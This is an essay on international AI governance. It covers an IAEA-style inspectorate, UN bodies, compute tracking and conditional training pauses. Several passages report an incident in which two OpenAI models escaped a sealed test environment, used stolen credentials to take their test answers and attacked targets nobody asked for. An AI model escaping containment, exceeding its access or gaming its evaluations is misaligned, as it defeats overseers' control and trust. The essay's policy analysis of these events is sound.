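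IAEA verification resembles an audit. Krawec (2026) explained in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that a facility counts and measures all its nuclear material and reports the type, quantity, form and location. The agency's analysts compare this report with earlier ones and with inspectors' on-site measurements. If someone has removed plutonium, the accounts should no longer balance.

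An audit of declared sites would miss a secret one, so the agency also collects news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts in a database that updates twice a day. Governments can volunteer information about their own trade or about other countries. Analysts compare all these sources with the declarations and the inspection results, and about once a year they conclude whether each country is meeting its obligations.

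The IAEA cannot punish anyone. When whistleblowers revealed a secret Iranian nuclear programme in the early 2000s, inspectors investigated, found a violation and reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from the sanctions. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which badly weakened the deal.

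The chemical weapons inspectorate has the same weakness. It can launch a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, a stronger power than most AI proposals include. But when it found Syria in violation in 2021, it could only suspend the country's privileges, and Russia, which supported Syria, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil concluded that inspectors can establish the facts but the great powers decide how to respond.

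### The main versions of the proposal

The academic debate began before ChatGPT, with the more general question of whether one central organisation should govern AI internationally or whether many smaller ones could manage. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp took up this question in *Fragmentation and the Future*, published in 2020. They thought that a central body would have more political weight and would save governments from duplicating work. But it might also be slow and hard to reform, and it would have to choose between strict rules that drive countries away and lax rules that achieve little. They warned that locking in a badly designed organisation could be worse than having none, and recommended watching whether the existing organisations began to coordinate on their own.

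OpenAI's May 2023 statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, proposed an international authority over any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. It would concentrate on risks to human survival and let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily following the rules the authority was likely to set.

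Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, divided the functions covered by the phrase "IAEA for AI" among four possible bodies: a commission to establish expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Only the standards organisation could become an inspectorate, and the paper left open whether governments would give it that role.

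In August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a report by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed that an international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. The organisation would examine whether a country's own regulators held AI developers to an international standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Countries in the scheme would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling them advanced chips.

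This design uses trade instead of the Security Council to enforce the rules. A country that broke them would lose customers even if a great power protected it diplomatically. However, certifiers would have to rely on a developer's own government for information, and that government may have reasons to be lenient with a national champion. The proposal also depends on large markets joining early, because exclusion from a small group of countries would do little harm.

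### Chips compared with uranium

The best-known rejection of the nuclear analogy is *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. Afina and Lewis called the IAEA extraordinarily successful apart from its failure to catch Iraq in the late 1980s, but argued that its success depended on physics. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI, by contrast, is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an open model.

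Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is better than critics allow. An inspectorate would track computing power instead of software, and the supply chain for advanced chips depends on very few companies. Brundage noted in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines it uses, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. An agency with access to this supply chain would know where the largest data centres were. Its inspectors could then check that no chips had disappeared and that nobody was smuggling out model weights on a thumb drive.

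Brundage's reply works well for finding data centres but less well for judging what happens inside them. An inventory can reveal that a government has diverted civil uranium to make a bomb, because the uranium will be missing. But chips stay in their racks after running a forbidden training job, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing wrong. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had computed, which is the central difficulty in verifying any treaty limit on training compute.

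Krawec avoided the general argument over the analogy and examined the IAEA's tools one at a time. She went through 24 of them and discussed three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
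| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because it depends on companies' willingness |
| Compulsory inventory of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the chips, memory, storage and cooling systems in each data centre | Low, because it needs a central body with power to demand them |

The tools become less feasible as they get closer to inspection. The low rating for hardware inventories mostly reflects the lack of an agency to collect them, so it is weak evidence against creating one. Krawec's comparison is more useful as a guide to what could start now. A public database would give future inspectors something to check declarations against, as the IAEA's database does for its inspectors, though they could not use it on its own to detect a training run that a company kept secret.

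### Who would have to accept inspectors

The IAEA deals with governments, but a few private companies build most frontier models, and they treat many of the details an inspector would want as trade secrets. Krawec proposes keeping this information confidential, as the IAEA already does with countries' declarations. Trager and colleagues would leave contact with the companies to national regulators. Both approaches seem workable, because aviation and banking regulators routinely handle commercial secrets.

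An AI agency with powers of inspection would need the agreement of the United States and China above all. Nuclear inspections fall mainly on countries without the bomb, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the civil sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same pattern would miss most of the computing power it was meant to inspect. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so inspectors who could visit every other country would see only about a tenth of it.

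The United States and China also hold vetoes in the Security Council. If an AI agency referred violations there, as the IAEA does, either country could block action against itself. This problem is harder than the one Afina and Lewis identified in 2023, because better detection would not solve it. The agency would depend on a prior agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Defenders can answer that the two governments might want such an agreement for their own reasons. Brundage argued that people almost everywhere oppose some outcomes, including AI that escapes human control and AI that makes biological weapons easy to build. Governments could negotiate minimum standards to prevent those outcomes and have auditors check everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each side would then know that its rival was taking basic precautions and would have less reason to abandon its own. An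 agency that only provided this reassurance would be worth having even if it could not punish anyone.

Iran shows the limit of that argument. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about its nuclear programme, yet bombs were falling on the country as Brundage wrote. Governments also disagreed about what he called the "last mile", in this case whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to inspect than a large enrichment plant. In AI, he expected inspectors to keep track of the ten largest data centres quite easily and the thousand largest with great difficulty. They might never notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down research.

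### A disputed danger, and very little time

Governments created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and they worried that talk of catastrophe was distracting people from known harms, especially to ethnic minorities and developing countries. Wasil, who was more sympathetic to an agency, agreed that the IAEA's founders had a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons and that there was not yet one about the danger of AI.

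That objection has weakened since 2023. The UN panel's first report, presented in July 2026, found that methods for controlling AI agents were lagging behind what the agents could do. Later that month, participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised cited a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. Such incidents show that frontier models can seriously damage computer systems, but they leave open whether AI could threaten human survival, as most IAEA-style proposals assume. An agency with a narrower purpose, such as checking how companies contain dangerous models during testing, would need less agreement about future risks.

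The panel also noted that waiting for agreement could mean getting clear evidence too late to act on it. An inspectorate would face a similar problem in its daily work. The Iran deal was meant to keep the country about a year from a nuclear weapon, so that diplomats would have time to respond if inspectors saw it moving closer. Brundage thought some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though he stressed that nobody knows.

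The IAEA's annual cycle would be too slow in any case. The panel estimated that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, or grow three- to eightfold in a year. An inspector's conclusion about a model could be out of date before the agency published it. Brundage tentatively suggested having AI systems help with the auditing, which would allow continuous checks but require governments to trust those systems.

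### What the United Nations built

Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and it published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with moving the UN's discussion from principles to institutions. The report recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a network to help poorer countries, an exchange for technical standards and a framework for sharing data. It also asked for an office to support these, which Guterres called "a small AI Office" in a statement published by the United Nations.

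The advisory body considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one at that stage. It said governments might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It did not say how serious the risks would have to become or who would judge.

Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue, neither of which has anything like powers of inspection. They committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and the General Assembly created them in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whose appointment Guterres announced at a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, according to UN India (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

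| | IAEA | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Compulsory declarations, its own inspections and open sources | Existing research | Whatever participants choose to share |
| Access to facilities | Yes, under agreements with each country | None | None |
| Result | A judgement on whether each country keeps its obligations | An annual report on risks, opportunities and impacts | An exchange of views and good practice |
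| Response to a violation | Referral to the Security Council | None | None |

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This is sensible for a scientific panel, but it leaves the Dialogue to decide what to do about the findings. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

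The preparations for Geneva suggest one reason why governments preferred these bodies to an inspectorate. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. A country with no frontier developers does not have the data centres that would be inspected, so it has more to gain from access to the technology than from inspections.

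The panel and the Dialogue came from a separate proposal by the agency's critics, though they could be called a *diluted* version of the agency. Afina and Lewis recommended in 2023 that any new body resemble the IPCC, which is roughly what the UN created. The agency is *still pending*, since no group of governments able to create it has voted it down.

### OpenAI's changing proposal

Altman returned to the idea at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported him as saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA" and that such a body should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. Over the next five months, OpenAI changed both the membership and the powers it proposed for the agency.

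In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a US-led global AI governance body that would include China, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane again mentioned the IAEA and suggested starting by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to similar institutes abroad. A fuller version of the story, published in Claims Journal under the same title (2026), added that White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

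By the G7 summit in France in June, the membership had narrowed. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Lehane told reporters that leaders and executives were coming together around a forum for "the different democratic countries" to set standards. He hoped the standards would also help secure continued access to frontier models, a pressing commercial concern days after the export controls on Anthropic. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them.

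Altman gave the fullest version in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He still cited the IAEA as a model and said the forum could help to govern the labs, but the functions he listed did not include inspection, the first power in OpenAI's 2023 list. SiliconANGLE identified enforcement as the open question, since outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were binding.

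One advantage of the July plan over the 2023 one is that it offers countries something they want, as the IAEA does. Krawec noted that the IAEA gives members in good standing nuclear technology and training, and governments' submissions to the Geneva meeting suggest that many of them would like a similar bargain. Losing access could also serve as a penalty that no Security Council veto would block. However, this penalty would have little effect on China, which has its own frontier developers.

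China is meanwhile building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way to share the technology more widely. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the organisation as more display than firm commitment. Some also feared that American and Chinese initiatives would split AI governance into two camps. An inspectorate belonging to one camp would then have little chance of entering the other's data centres.

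### The request from Barbados

The nuclear comparison came up again at the UN in September, during the contest to succeed Guterres. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, said AI needed regulation like that for nuclear weapons and called on the United States and China to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She did not propose an agency or inspections in that interview. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Guterres warned the same day that isolated voluntary pauses would not work if nobody could verify them.

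Guterres went further on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. The summit called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

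"Independent oversight" is the closest the UN leadership has come to proposing an inspectorate since 2023, but the published outline does not specify who would do the overseeing. The phrase could cover inspectors with a right to enter data centres or a group of experts who read whatever the companies send them. The outline also does not require anyone to declare facilities, and it does not explain what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

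Other speakers in Bridgetown had clearer ideas about penalties and, like Trager and colleagues, proposed enforcing rules through markets. President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept agreed security principles before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every sale to give the buyer the right to cut off a model in an emergency. Small countries could demand such terms without waiting for a treaty, although a seller might refuse to supply those countries.

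Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will face the deadline. Governments had not yet chosen that successor at the start of the month. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the Security Council's tenth informal poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Tanner and colleagues reported that participants doubted in July that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open model causes an incident.

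## Conditional pauses in training

Licences and inspections require a government, but a developer can stop its own training runs at any time. Proposals to stop or slow training come in three forms. A fixed moratorium stops every developer for a set period. A conditional pause stops a developer only if a specified warning sign appears or safeguard is missing. Pacing slows development, for instance by requiring a wait between models.

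*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The three forms differ on these points and on who must stop.

| | Fixed moratorium | Conditional pause | Waiting period (a form of pacing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The start date | Tests find a dangerous capability without matching safeguards | A developer finishes a significantly more capable model |
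| Who judges | Nobody, once the rule says which systems count | The developer, an outside auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | A government agency |
| Who must stop | Every developer training a system above the line | The developer of that model and, in some versions, developers of similar ones | Nobody stops training, but the developer may not use the new model to improve later ones |
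| What ends it | The end of the period | Safeguards that meet the standard | The end of the wait, unless the agency extends it |

### The six-month letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The institute argued that a pause was realistic because society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects.

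Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and tens of thousands of people eventually joined them. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some people on the early list of signatories denied any involvement. The British government showed no interest in a moratorium. In a white paper published the same week, it promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI.

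No lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow. When Anthropic began to discuss a pause of its own, the Future of Life Institute recalled the letter in its *Statement* of June 2026 and conceded that the labs had not heeded its call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) rejected the letter for a different reason, arguing that nobody could have used a pause well in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, though it comes from the head of a company that the letter asked to stop. It is less convincing about government, because legislators had almost no rules for the models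 and could have used the six months whatever the models were like.

The demand for a six-month pause best fits the outcome *abandoned by its advocates*. It lost its purpose once developers had trained models well beyond GPT-4, and the institute now warns about superintelligence.

### Promises to stop if a test goes badly

A moratorium with a fixed end date expires whether or not anyone has made the technology safer. During 2023, METR and other researchers developed an alternative that tied the pause to evidence. A developer would promise to delay release or further training of any model with a specified dangerous capability until specified safeguards were in place. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon might require security good enough to prevent theft of its weights.

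A conditional pause doesn't restrict a developer's training unless its tests reveal a danger. People who disagree about how likely that is can therefore commit to the same conditional pause, but they could not all support the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, extended the idea from one company to the whole industry. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the capability and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. In the four versions Alaga and Schuett described, developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hand the testing to a single auditor, or pause because the law requires it.

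Companies adopted only the first version. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each level required. The company committed to pausing if it could not provide those measures. OpenAI made a similar pledge in its own policy for the highest risk tier, "critical".

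The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to hold a company to such a pledge. Two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and used stolen credentials to take the answers to their test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not yet confirmed whether the episode crossed it. The company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and Sam Altman said that the breach had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI may well have acted responsibly, but it alone judged whether the threshold had been crossed, and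 the public could not tell whether it had paused because of its policy or what would allow it to resume.

### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic removed its own commitment five months before that breach, when it released the third version of its policy on 24 February 2026. The company presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The old policy had what Semafor called a binary trigger, which required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses.

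The company's main reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, the company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models.

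Williams and Freund identified perverse incentives as another of Anthropic's concerns. If a bad test result obliges a company to stop, its staff have a reason to judge the result less serious. That problem is real, but it supports having someone outside the company judge the results as much as it supports dropping the promise.

Critics answered that the promise was meant for competition, since a developer doesn't need a commitment to help it stop when it loses nothing by stopping. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Mowshowitz credited the company with honesty, since breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it in secret or rewriting it just before a release. Others concluded that no lab's safety commitments were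 worth anything.

The critics are right that Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. A commitment that lapses when rivals speed up would almost never bind, because they nearly always are speeding up. Anthropic's version of the conditional pause was therefore *adopted then reversed*, after about two years and five months. OpenAI's pledge was still in place in July 2026.

### Why a developer gains little by stopping alone

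Anthropic's argument about competition has a standard form in game theory. In it, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop training. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, counting both profit and safety. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

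If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A does better to continue in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' position in July.

A developer that stops alone gets a zero because, according to Anthropic, it loses its market and influence while the other developer builds the dangerous model anyway. In its June essay, the company wrote that a lone pause would change which developer was ahead without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing.

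The result depends on the payoff of 4, which assumes that a developer would rather win the race than have everyone stop. A developer that expected the next model to cause a catastrophe would not value winning so highly. If the 4s become 2s, A's best choice is to stop when B stops and to continue when B continues. Neither developer then has a reason to cheat, as long as each is confident that the other will stop.

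The table also leaves out any effect of one company's example on the others. Amodei believes this effect is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described having new recruits tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, after which those companies became more interested in the practice. If example works that well, stopping alone is worth more than zero, and the case for dropping the February commitment is weaker than Kaplan made it sound. Still, a safety practice that helps with recruitment is much easier to copy than a halt in training.

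### What verification or a legal duty would change

With verification, each developer could promise to stop for as long as the other did, and check that the promise was kept. If only one stopped, it would resume once it noticed that the other had not, so the lasting outcomes would be both stopping, with a payoff of 3 each, or neither stopping, with a payoff of 1 each. Anthropic took this position in a June essay, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic's 2023 policy had made stopping conditional on the danger of its own model, and the June essay added the conduct of its rivals.

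A legal duty to stop would change the payoffs. If the law imposed a penalty worth more than 1 on any developer that continued, stopping would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. The payoff for continuing would fall from 4 to below 3 if the other developer stopped, and from 1 to below 0 if the other continued. The penalty would not apply to a rival in another country, which could still get 4 by continuing while the domestic developer stopped.

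A duty would also solve a legal problem that verification makes worse. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors to restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead pointed out that a coordinated pause takes this form. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement and runs little legal risk. But when developers commit to a pause, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, they create evidence for a case against them. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

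Arguing that the pause was for safety might not work either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thought a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubted that a company's lawyers would want to test this, since a company that lost would owe three times the damages. If a statute required developers to stop at specified thresholds, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead called this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A more modest step would be for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain how they would treat a pause for safety. The agencies had opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between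 competitors.

### The revival of summer 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories, who numbered more than 1,200 within a day, included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

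The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for deliberate pacing. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

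The vague request made such a wide coalition possible, but it also made the statement easy to support for companies that had no intention of slowing down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The statement is still a marked change from 2023, when the labs ignored outsiders who asked them to stop.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

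Amodei went further than the employees' statement that month by calling for companies to slow down. He said AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second reason was that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

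His plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether the company kept its commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Their support required little of them at that stage, because the steps that would slow a company down depended on other companies and governments.

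The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration called "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

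Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators could provide some of the verification a joint slowdown would need. But controls, audits and board oversight do not require a company to slow down, so the accord did not change the payoffs in the table.

### The November plan and the six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases, which goes beyond the framework Anthropic had proposed in June. It also introduced a speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

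Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

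Anthropic also took several steps alone. It adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.

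The six-week delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In form this was a small conditional pause, triggered by a missing safeguard, with Anthropic judging whether the condition was met. Nine months earlier, the company had argued that it made no sense to promise a pause of this kind while competitors were racing ahead. Without such a promise, Anthropic can still pause, but it remains free not to do so next time.

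Amodei considered six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used its model to estimate a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

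Six weeks is the delay to one training run, whereas the group's estimate concerns the date on which AI becomes dangerously capable. That date depends heavily on research, which Anthropic did not stop. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and finding better methods with existing models, so a run that begins in January can benefit from what they learned since November. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. The estimate also leaves out the purpose of the pause. If better security prevents the theft of the weights, the six weeks will have been useful even if they hardly change the date.

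The same model suggests that the waiting period would do more:

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. This result does not independently confirm Lifland's figures, since it rests on the same assumptions. Lifland's figures for the longer wait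 also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even so, they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

A legal waiting period is still pending. Anthropic's 14-day experiment does not count as adoption, because it is much shorter than the proposed period and the company can end it at will.

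### Objections from both directions

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. Critics had said much the same of licensing, which they thought would protect established companies. The charge fits the plan's risk assessments and resident evaluators better than its waiting period. Assessments and evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. The waiting period would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly slow the leaders and give the companies behind them time to catch up. But Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a critic could reasonably ask why a public rule should preserve that advantage.

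Others objected that the plan would slow AI far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, concluded that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. His comparison depends on nobody being able to locate the edge. Amodei thinks evaluators and better research can find it in time, and that less careful developers will overtake anyone who stops.

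Lifland accepted that rivals matter but still wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so no purely domestic measure could be enough. If China refused to negotiate a slowdown, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland's plan depends on a treaty that both governments would sign and could verify.

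## Treaty limits on computing power and a halt to superintelligence

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early proposal for a worldwide cap, intended to impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The slowdown that Lifland wants the United States and China to negotiate would probably need a similar numerical cap, because governments that distrust each other need a limit they can both measure.

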